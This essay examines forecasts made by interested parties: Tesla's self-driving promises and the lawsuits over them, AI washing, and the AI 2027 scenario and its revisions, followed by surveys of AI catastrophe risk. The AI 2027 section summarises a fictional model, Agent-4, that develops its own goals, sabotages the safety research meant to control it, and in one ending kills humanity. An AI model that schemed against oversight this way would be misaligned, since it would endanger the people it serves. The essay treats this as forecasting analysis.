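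Tesla's cars have improved a lot in that time. FSD now steers on nearly all roads, though the driver still has to supervise. In May 2026, recent Model Ys became the first cars to pass a new driver-assistance benchmark from the US road safety agency. Tesla also runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel in parts of several cities in Texas and Florida. Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said customers' own cars would drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027. Owners would have to add their cars to Tesla's fleet, so the cars would drive themselves only inside the robotaxi zones, which mostly exclude highways.

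According to *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, a 2025 court order published by FindLaw, Thomas LoSavio bought a package of driver-assistance features for $5,000 and Full Self-Driving (FSD) for another $3,000 in early 2017. He says he had read that a Tesla would soon cross the country by itself, and assumed he would have the software within a year or two. At least 3,595 people bought FSD between November 2016 and May 2017. At $3,000 each, they paid about $11 million for an ability that no Tesla had. The price of FSD later rose as high as $15,000, according to a *Class Action Complaint* that more buyers filed in June 2026.

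### What investors have to prove

Tesla investors sued in February 2023, alleging that Musk and the company had misled them from 2019 to 2023 about how safe its self-driving technology was, what it could already do and when it would reach full autonomy. They had to show that his statements were false or misleading when he made them, and that he meant to deceive or was extremely reckless. Both are harder to show for a forecast than for a claim about the present.

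Courts treat many forecasts, such as "We'll have full autonomy next year," as opinions because they aren't yet true or false, unlike claims about the present such as "Every car has the hardware for full autonomy." Under *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, an opinion can still mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if it omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. For example, an executive who says "I think we'll get there next year, because our cars already cross cities unaided" would be misleading investors if no car had done so.

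Companies can avoid liability for optimistic statements so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on them, such as "our future is bright". Lawyers call this puffery. A forecast that names a year is much less vague, yet when a district judge dismissed the suit in September 2024, she accepted Tesla's argument that several of the statements about timing and safety were puffery, according to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. This defence is uncomfortable for a forecaster, because if no reasonable person should have relied on the forecast, Musk could have said so when he made it.

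The safe harbour, which Congress created in 1995, protects forecasts more directly. A private suit over a forward-looking statement fails if the company labels it as forward-looking and adds meaningful cautions that name the important things that could make the result different. On an earnings call, the speaker can point to a written document that contains them. The suit also fails if the investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treats these as separate defences, so a company with good enough cautions is protected even if its chief executive didn't believe the forecast.

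That court had already applied the safe harbour to Tesla in *Friedman v. Tesla* (2021), a suit over Musk's 2017 statements about making 5,000 cars a week. Factory staff had allegedly told him that the goal was unreasonable. The law firm Davis Polk explains, in *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*, that such internal disagreement does not by itself establish intent to deceive. That seems right as law, since a manager may honestly disagree with his engineers, but customers and investors would still have liked to know about the disagreement.

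Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reported that the judge in the self-driving suit found most of the statements to be within the safe harbour, too general, or not false when Musk made them. The investors appealed, and in December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on narrower grounds in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). It found that at least four of the eight statements about timing were clearly opinions, and that the investors had alleged nothing to show that Musk didn't honestly believe them. Tesla had also warned repeatedly that development might take longer than planned. Musk had sold many of his shares, but he did so after the bad news was out and needed the cash to buy Twitter. Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026)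 reported in January that the court had refused to rehear the case.

The court did not find that Musk was sincere. Investors must set out facts that strongly suggest fraud before they can demand the company's internal documents, and these investors could not. The ruling also sets no precedent, so another court could treat an AI company's forecast dates differently.

### Customers and regulators

LoSavio's suit, on behalf of Tesla's customers, relies on consumer law, so the safe harbour does not apply. He alleges that Tesla misled buyers at the October 2016 press conference by claiming that every new car had the hardware for full self-driving and that a Tesla would drive itself across the country by the end of 2017. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him pursue claims based on both statements. In August 2025 she also allowed thousands of Californian buyers to sue together, but only over the hardware.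 The hardware claim had been on Tesla's website for almost eight years, whereas a 2017 tweet about the coast-to-coast drive had drawn about 300 engagements. She left the forecast out of the joint case because too few buyers could be shown to have seen it, not because it was a forecast.

The hardware claim has not held up. Musk later said on an earnings call that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had bought FSD, and that he was "kind of glad that not that many people bought" it. In October 2026 shareholders put a question about those upgrades among their top five for the quarterly call, and Tesla skipped it, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026).

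Five days before that call, the Ninth Circuit threw out Lin's order. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges saw too many individual questions about what each buyer had read. They did not decide whether Tesla had misled anyone, and the case is still pending. The drivers have since asked the full court to restore the class action, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. If it refuses, hardly anyone will hire a lawyer to recover $3,000 alone.

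Regulators have had more success challenging the names of Tesla's products than anyone has had challenging Musk's predictions about them. In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case alleging that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misled drivers. A judge let it proceed in 2024, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Clears Hurdle in Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was deceptive, but held back a 30-day suspension of Tesla's sales licence to give the company time to change its marketing. Two months later the department announced that Tesla had complied. Germany also objected to the name "Full Self-Driving", and Tesla now calls the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026).

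### Share offerings and "AI washing"

The safe harbour does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, or statements by companies that don't yet report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. These exclusions matter to AI companies now filing with regulators. A private AI company that forecasts AGI while raising money is not protected by the safe harbour, and would gain its protection only after an IPO.

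Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing gave the figure for how much of its code Claude writes. If the company put a date for AGI in the prospectus for its initial public offering, the statutory safe harbour that protected Tesla would not cover the forecast, even with cautionary language. Investors who bought the shares could sue over a material misstatement in the offering documents without proving intent to deceive. The *Omnicare* rule would still protect an honest opinion, but the company would be taking a serious risk if it left out its own contrary evidence. Once it was listed and reporting, the safe harbour could cover its later forecasts.

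Regulators have mostly punished false claims about the AI a company already uses, known as AI washing, rather than exaggerated forecasts. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia had falsely told clients that its machine learning used their personal data to choose investments. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed the app's purchases when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

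Cases about what a company's AI can do now are easier because an investigator can check the claim. This gives companies an incentive to make forecasts instead. A company that falsely says its AI can already do something risks a fine, but saying the AI will do it next year can bring in the same money at much less risk.

### What readers should do with an interested forecast

A company's forecast deserves suspicion because the company gains if people believe it, whether or not it comes true. This gives the company a reason to publish on weak evidence, and it can lead even sincere forecasters to judge the evidence too favorably. Readers usually can't see the evidence, so the company should disclose what it stands to gain, and readers should discount the forecast.

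A forecast is weaker evidence when the forecaster profits from making it. Suppose a reader thinks AGI by 2027 is 20% likely. If a disinterested expert would forecast AGI by 2027 60% of the time when it was coming and 10% of the time when it wasn't, his forecast should raise her estimate to 60%. If someone who profits from the forecast would make it 80% of the time when AGI was coming and 40% of the time when it wasn't, his forecast should raise her estimate only to 33%. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would show the same effect. The same reasoning gives extra weight to statements against the speaker's interest, so a delay that Tesla announces is more believable than a date it promises.

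The discount for self-interest applies to the author's word, not to reasons that readers can check. Disclosing the interest doesn't help much on its own. It was widely known that Musk ran Tesla, and people still bought the self-driving option. It can also be hard to tell which way an interest biases a forecast. Dario Amodei's warning about office jobs might help sell his company's models or lead to tighter regulation of them. Sceptics also have books and lectures to sell.

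Forecasts often bring in money before anyone can tell whether they were right, which is much of the reason hype works. *The mechanisms of AI hype and its planetary and social costs* (2024), by Markelius, Wright and colleagues, describes the fear of missing out as one cause of hype. It cites an estimate that generative AI attracted $2.5 billion of funding in 2022 and $14.2 billion in the next six months. A forecast with a date adds to that fear because it gives businesses a deadline. Other people may suffer later if the forecast is wrong. Markelius and colleagues recall that Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, once forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. When AI failed to live up to such hopes, researchers generally found it hard to get funding.

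### Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is a good test of the argument. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He also founded an investment firm based on the same thesis, and by summer 2025 its fund held more than $1.5 billion.

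He certainly gains if people believe him, because believers buy the shares he owns and some give him their money to invest. But he was open about the firm when the essay came out, and the essay explained its reasoning in enough detail for other people to check it. They found that AI spending had exceeded his projections, that revenue had fallen short of them, and that he was wrong to expect openly available models to fade. With a year to go, his date for AGI looks far better than most people would have guessed in 2024. Readers would have done well to check the trends he cited and give his word less weight.

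His defenders can also argue that the fund counts in his favour, since somebody who invests in his own forecast loses money if it is wrong. This is a fair point about his sincerity, but the fund is weaker evidence for the date. Shares in chip makers and power companies can rise sharply even if AGI doesn't come until 2035. They can also rise because investors are mistaken, and a manager who sells in time still profits. Much of the money at risk belongs to clients, too, and fund managers typically take a share of gains but not of losses.

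Musk was Tesla's largest individual shareholder throughout his run of missed dates. His stake may show that he believed in the company, but it did nothing to improve his forecasts, and a person whose fortune depends on a view may find it harder to give up. A wager on AGI by the end of 2027, with a resolution criterion, would be better evidence of what Aschenbrenner thinks about that date, because it would pay only if AGI arrived by then, however many people he had persuaded.

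### What the law leaves to ethics

Congress had good reasons to make the law lenient. It wanted companies to tell investors about their plans, and if every missed date brought a lawsuit, executives would say little of use. The threat of prison, which Italian experts faced after the L'Aquila earthquake, would silence people even faster. But a lenient law also permits forecasts that people shouldn't publish.

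In January 2021 Musk said he was "highly confident" that Tesla's cars would drive themselves more reliably than a human that year. Tesla was much more guarded in its letters to California's regulator in late 2020 and March 2021, explaining that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement" and declining to commit to full autonomy by the end of the year. The Ninth Circuit reasonably saw no strong sign of fraud in this, since a company can be hopeful and doubtful at once. But customers who were about to spend thousands of dollars on the self-driving option needed to hear Tesla's doubts as plainly as its confidence.

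## The AI 2027 scenario

Tesla disclosed its doubts about Elon Musk's dates to a regulator, where few customers would look. Daniel Kokotajlo and his four co-authors did publish their doubts about the year 2027, but when *AI 2027* came out on 3 April 2025, the most important one was in a footnote. Readers had more reason to trust Kokotajlo than a company. He and his co-authors were not selling a product, as Tesla was. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reported that week that he had left OpenAI the year before because he thought it was acting recklessly. An earlier scenario of his, from 2021, had also predicted $100 million training runs and American limits on chip exports.

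### The story and how they wrote it

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they speed up the company's progress on algorithms by 50%. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal its newest model, Agent-2. In March OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Each model helps build the next. By autumn a later model, Agent-4, has goals of its own, and staff find signs that it is sabotaging the research meant to keep it under control.

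A whistleblower tells the *New York Times* about Agent-4, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using it while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The scenario then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, AI becomes superintelligent (much better than the best people at every intellectual task) by the end of 2027, and in 2030 it kills almost everybody with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design just in time, and people stay in control.

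The team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and began again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, another co-author, says this probably contributed greatly to its success.

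Five supplements to AI 2027 gave the reasoning on computing power, timelines, the speed of progress after coding is automated, AI goals and security. The scenario used the computing forecast more or less directly. The timelines forecast came later and mainly explained the authors' thinking, because shifting the scenario's events by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting.

All this detail made the story less likely to come true, and the authors accepted that. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the misaligned AI develops. He thought a specific guess would be more useful than a vague one, because other people could say where they disagreed.

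Nearly a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that millions eventually read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance, who told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had. Yoshua Bengio recommended it, with the caution that nobody has a crystal ball. The team had wanted a wide audience, and Lifland says the attention was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

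### The year in the title

When the team began drafting in early 2024, Kokotajlo gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2027. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved this median to 2028. Lifland's median was 2031. Both still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, or close to it. They considered setting the story a year later but decided that the extra work would not change its implications.

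On balance, nobody on the team expected AI to progress as fast as it does in the story. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, explains the gap well. If a writer always picks the most plausible next step, the story leaves out every surprise, such as a war over Taiwan or a sudden tariff on chips. Such surprises can delay AI much more than lucky breaks can speed it up. The researcher admired the scenario but predicted that people would look back on it as too fast, and wished that warnings about this had been more visible than in places like the first footnote.

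The title also supports the critics' complaint, because it gave a year and most people saw it first. Six weeks after publication, the *New York Times* ran Douthat's (2025) *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". One note in the scenario describes AI's rise past all human ability "over the course of 2027" as "roughly our median guess". The guess is about how long that rise takes once it starts, but a hurried reader could easily think it is about the year. The introduction to the PDF edition acknowledges that much of the story is guesswork but doesn't mention the difference between the most likely year and the median.

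Kokotajlo replied that the footnote was the first one, that he had explained the point to the *New York Times* journalist who covered the launch, and that he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of it. The timelines supplement also presented several forecasts, including one from the forecasting firm FutureSearch with a median of 2032 for the superhuman coder. Lifland concedes that the name made people focus on the date more than the team expected. He thinks the overall effect was still good, because many readers came to see that AGI could arrive soon.

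The footnote is enough to clear AI 2027 of deceiving anyone, but not to inform the readers for whom Alexander made the story so readable, since they are the least likely to open a footnote. It also helps little that readers' views moved in the right direction, because the same could be said of any exaggeration of a real danger. The difference was one year for Kokotajlo's own view, which mattered little, and four years for Lifland's, which mattered more. One sentence on the front page would have fixed the problem, but AI 2027 did not include it until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

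### The model and the wrong graph

The most detailed outside criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal, and it concerned the forecasting model behind the timelines supplement. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. The supplement extended the trend in time horizons until it reached the length it estimated a superhuman coder would need.

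They gave about 40% of the weight to a curve on which every doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T$ months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

$$T+0.9\,T+0.9^2\,T+\dots=\frac{T}{1-0.9}=10\,T$$

If each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, and the first takes AI 2027's central figure of 4.5 months, AI could do tasks of unlimited length after 45 months, whatever its initial time horizon. The 10% was a guess, but the first version of the model treated it as certain. When someone changed the initial time horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035. Titotal then drew six curves that each arguably fitted METR's data, and their dates for superhuman coding ranged from less than a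 year away to never.

Another part of the supplement fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills. The forecasters considered this curve when choosing dates for the simulation, but the simulation used only their chosen dates, not the curve itself. The write-up didn't make this clear.

The scenario also contained a plain error. Its main graph of time horizons, which climbed to a superhuman coder in March 2027, did not come from the model. Lifland had drawn it with a simpler formula and meant to replace it, but ran out of time before the launch. Kokotajlo and Alexander posted new test results against the curve as mild support for the forecast, but a match with a curve the model did not produce does not show whether the model is any good.

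The authors took the criticism well. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, dropped one of their arguments, and announced in July 2025 that updates to the forecast had moved its median a year and a half later. They took until December to replace the incorrect graph. The correction happened to help them, because by early 2026 time horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the wrong curve, but 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the real model.

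Lifland agreed that readers could come away not knowing how much the model relied on intuitive choices, but he hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer because it might make people outside his circle dismiss work he thought informative. He added that this might be motivated reasoning, and it probably was, at least in part. A forecaster who leaves out a weakness because readers would give it too much weight is deciding for them how much it matters.

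Titotal and the AI 2027 forecasters still disagree about whether anyone should publish such a model. Titotal would rather people made plans that work under extreme uncertainty than trust a model without strong evidence behind it. The forecasters answer that theirs is the least bad model available and that people who make decisions have to assume some date. They have a point, since someone who ignores every model still assumes a timeline without examining it. But simulations and probability curves look like measurement, and here they rested largely on judgement. The forecasters could easily have labelled them that way, though the forecast would then have carried less authority.

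### From climbdown to self-grading

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, describes how the median forecasts had moved. The table also includes the change that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) announced in April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. AGI here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

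| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

These are not the first big changes. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by late 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

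In January 2026 the press reported that the forecasts had moved later. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* ran similar stories. The authors objected that they had never been confident of 2027, and that journalists had compared their old most likely year with a new median. The delay is nearly four years if measured from the title's 2027 to Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030, but about two and a half years if measured between his old and new medians. Several papers had also mistaken the date on the project's new website, which came from Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view.

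The complaint is right on every count, but the two forecasters admitted that they hadn't made their old medians or their new most likely year prominent. The title encouraged the journalists' mistake. The like-for-like change was also large. Within ten months of publication, both men had added years to their forecasts, because progress looked slower than in the story or because their model had been wrong.

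A month later, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the group's own predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress overall had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on a test of fixing real software bugs was 74.5%, below the 85% predicted for mid-2025. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. The group also estimated that AI was speeding up research less than forecast, mostly because it now thought its estimate of the initial speed-up had been too high.

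When AI 2027's authors graded their own forecasts, they chose a harsher method than they could have. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, which had kept pace fairly well, so averaging all fifteen would have given 75%. They averaged by category instead and led with the lower figure. They graded the qualitative predictions more leniently, and verdicts such as "seems broadly accurate" are hard to check. One reader pointed out that the scenario describes companies updating their models "frequently" without specifying how often. To their credit, the authors marked one long passage as an easy prediction because it was already true when they published it.

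In July they raised the estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%.

### The forecast recovers

In April, the medians had already started to move earlier. Kokotajlo moved his date for an automated coder (an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. This was a large change to base on an impression, and much like the choices titotal had criticized.

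FutureSearch, whose forecasters had thought the original story far-fetched, reviewed it the same month in *AI 2027 Update* (2026), which lists parallels that unnerved them. In the story, training a model to write code also makes it a good hacker. Anthropic reported that the hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos Preview had emerged in the same way, and held the model back from general release, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. Other parallels are looser. FutureSearch compares a company in the story sidelining employees who sympathise with AI safety to the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic itself. A story with so many events was always likely to resemble the news in some ways. FutureSearch acknowledges that it is hard to score a story for accuracy, and moved its median by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

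In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. Such an AI would be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

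The team's own model had not predicted this. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, which forecast the fastest progress, had given a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November a probability of under 4%. Unlikely outcomes do occur, but the team concluded that the model was wrong and could not yet say why. People had called them alarmists for a year and a half, but this time they had underestimated the speed-up.

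The new forecast also needs some caution, because it depends heavily on one estimate with a wide range, and the post was published in a hurry with a warning that the modelling might contain errors. One of its methods keeps only the runs of the failed model that match METR's figure, which gives a median of February 2027. The conclusion doesn't depend on that model, because the simpler methods, which extend recent trends, mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

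Other people also changed their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause, though many sceptics remain. On 19 November, Croxton (2026) wrote in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on the government technology site Nextgov, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

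### Judging a forecast before its date

*AI 2027* looked discredited in January 2026, but by November the same forecast looked plausible, and possibly even too slow. Critics who declared it refuted in January were relying on ten months of progress and its authors' own change of mind. Admirers who declare it vindicated now are also judging too early, because the scenario doesn't predict a superhuman coder until March 2027 or superintelligence until that December.

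Even the outcome at the end of 2027 will settle less than people expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kokotajlo gave AGI by the end of 2027 a 35% chance when he published, and a sceptic gave it 3%. AGI arriving by then would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by about twelve to one (35 against 3), while its absence would favour the sceptic's by only about three to two (97 against 65). A miss would therefore count modestly against him, though the title *AI 2027* will make it seem decisive.

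The forecast may also never be tested. Since August the authors have stated explicitly that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and they are now urging companies not to develop it that fast. If a pause works, nobody will learn whether the 2027 date was right. This is awkward for a forecaster, but they stated the condition before that date.

When AI 2027 was published in April 2025, readers could already check whether its graph matched its model and whether its front page explained the choice of year. By February 2026, they could also check its predictions for 2025. A fair critic in January could have written that AI progress was about two-thirds as fast as the scenario predicted, that its model was fragile, and that nobody yet knew whether its predictions for 2027 were right.

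### Does a story about a race feed the race?

Some critics worry less about the scenario's date than about its effect on relations with China. In the story, Chinese spies steal the model, Chinese leaders pool their country's computing power, and American officials hear that a pause could give China the lead. One commentator argued that people broadly took it as a cautionary tale about competition with China, whatever its intended message. Another feared that, like Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay, it would help to justify a more hostile American policy and so raise the risk of a war between great powers. If the story leads American officials to hurry because they expect China to race, and China speeds up in response, it will have helped to cause the race it describes.

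AI 2027 is presented as a prediction, "not a recommendation or exhortation," and its website states a preference for slowing down over racing. The plot supports this, because the decision to keep racing gets everyone killed. People warn of dangers to prevent them, and it would be odd to forbid a warning about an arms race just because it mentions the other side.

Readers may take AI 2027 as a warning or as a call to build AI faster, depending on which half of the story they believe. If they accept that companies can't yet control the systems it describes, a two-month lead is worthless, since the winner of the race would lose control of its AI. If they believe only the part about spies, they will want better security and faster development. Lifland and colleagues use the risk of Chinese theft in November as a reason to pause, but an official who isn't worried about misaligned AI could use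 the same risk as a reason to hurry.

The authors could have foreseen this. The happier ending doesn't help, because in it the American AI turns out to be safe and the Chinese one doesn't, which a hawk can read as a case for American victory. Lifland says they tried for a while to write a slowdown that left more time to make AI safe, but couldn't make the politics believable. They warned readers that they weren't recommending this ending either, and promised recommendations later.

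There is little evidence about the effect in either direction. Vance told Douthat that he was worried, which is the purpose of a warning, but that doesn't show what he would do about it. The race with China is also among the weaker parts of the forecast so far. FutureSearch noted in April that nothing visible in the past year's events matched China's large role in the story, and the MIRI researcher had doubted from the start that Chinese intelligence would use up its best spies to steal a model so early.

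Their best answer to the objection is their next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in the summer of 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI progress, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious development. For more than a year before its publication, readers who wanted to know what to do about the race had only the two endings of *AI 2027* to choose from, and the authors recommended neither.

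## Published chances of an AI catastrophe

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, AI kills almost everybody in 2030. Readers can check much of that story as the months pass, including when AI takes over coding. A bare statement that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 gives them far less to check. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to check the forecast, and if it doesn't, the forecaster can point out that she gave survival a 90% chance.

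If one forecaster put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another put it at 0.4%, survival would favour the second forecast by only about 1.1 to one (99.6% against 90%), which is too little to change many minds.

The Brier score does not reward honest forecasts of a catastrophe that would leave nobody to score them. It rewards honesty only when forecasts are scored whether or not the event happens. These forecasts can be scored only if people survive, so a forecaster who announces a risk of $p$ scores $p^2$ whatever she believes, and she gets the best possible score by announcing zero. Judging these forecasters by results alone would therefore reward them for saying that there was no danger.

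### How forecasters arrived at their numbers

The most careful attempt to collect such numbers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were a roughly even mix of superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier contests on short-term questions, and experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers after reading other people's. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

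| What AI does by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

About 88 superforecasters answered these questions, but only about 30 AI experts did.

The organisers couldn't pay people for being right about 2100, so they rewarded them for predicting what the other participants would say. This gives forecasters a reason to take other people's evidence seriously, but it also rewards them for foreseeing a shared mistake. The participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower risks. The median for extinction was 0.088% in the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% in the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. This is weaker evidence for the lower numbers than it appears, because the superforecasters were no better than the experts at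 predicting what experts thought. Their advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together.

Surveys reach many more people but require much less effort from each. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents asked about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power gave a median answer of 5%. Those asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI gave a median of 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way the outcome could happen, so the second event can't be more likely than the first. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted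 themselves, but a median that doubles when the question gets narrower is not a precise measurement. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill.

Individuals' estimates vary far more. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at 10%. His definition includes any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, not only extinction. One of his critics, James Fodor, estimated 0.0005%, which is 20,000 times smaller. In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years, and in September 2025 Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly".

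Hinton has also said that his own estimate is above 50%, and that he gives the lower figure to allow for people he knows who think the danger is smaller. Both are honest estimates, but only the higher one is his view before he adjusts for other people's. A reader who averages Hinton's public figure with those of other experts counts the other experts' views twice, and can avoid this only by knowing which estimate Hinton gave.

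The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did the most to show his working. He estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and do, say, a trillion dollars of damage. He split this into four steps, each conditional on the ones before:

- People can build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power, at a price they can afford (65%).
- They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
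- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive anyway (40%).
- Some of the systems people use do seek power, with damage on that scale (65%).

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\approx 0.14$$

Two more steps, from great damage to an existential catastrophe, lowered the figure to 5%, though he later raised it to over 10%. The 14% for the first four steps is sensitive to small changes. Adding ten percentage points to each step raises it to 25%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 6%. But a reader who disagrees with a step can replace its probability and recalculate. Giving the third step 10%, for example, lowers the 14% to about 3%.

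### Whether good forecasters are the ones to believe

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a follow-up that scored the tournament questions whose answers could be checked by then. It found no relation between participants' accuracy on these near-term questions and the long-term risks they had forecast. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

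Both groups underestimated AI progress. The follow-up looked at four results: scores on three standard tests of AI models and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given these results a probability of 9.7%, and the AI experts 24.6%. For the gold medal alone, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%. This is some reason to trust the AI experts more about the speed of AI progress, though the four results are hardly independent. They give less reason to trust the experts about extinction, since someone can predict how well a model will do in mathematics without knowing whether a later model will try to kill people.

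After the tournament, the organisers asked many participants to suppose that AGI, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 only a 13% chance. Their low estimate of extinction therefore rested partly on their belief that AGI would probably not arrive by then, which looks much worse now than it did in 2022. By their own reasoning, anyone who now thinks AGI by 2070 is likely would put the chance of extinction at about four times the superforecasters' original figure.

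Most of the gap between the groups would remain. The experts' estimate was nine times the superforecasters' before the supposition and six times afterwards. The groups disagree more about whether very capable AI would turn against people and whether it could kill them all. The superforecasters' teams argued about how an AI could reach people in remote places and why it would try.

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A writer who cites 0.38% as what superforecasters think today is misreporting them, though the institute did nothing wrong by publishing the figure with its date.

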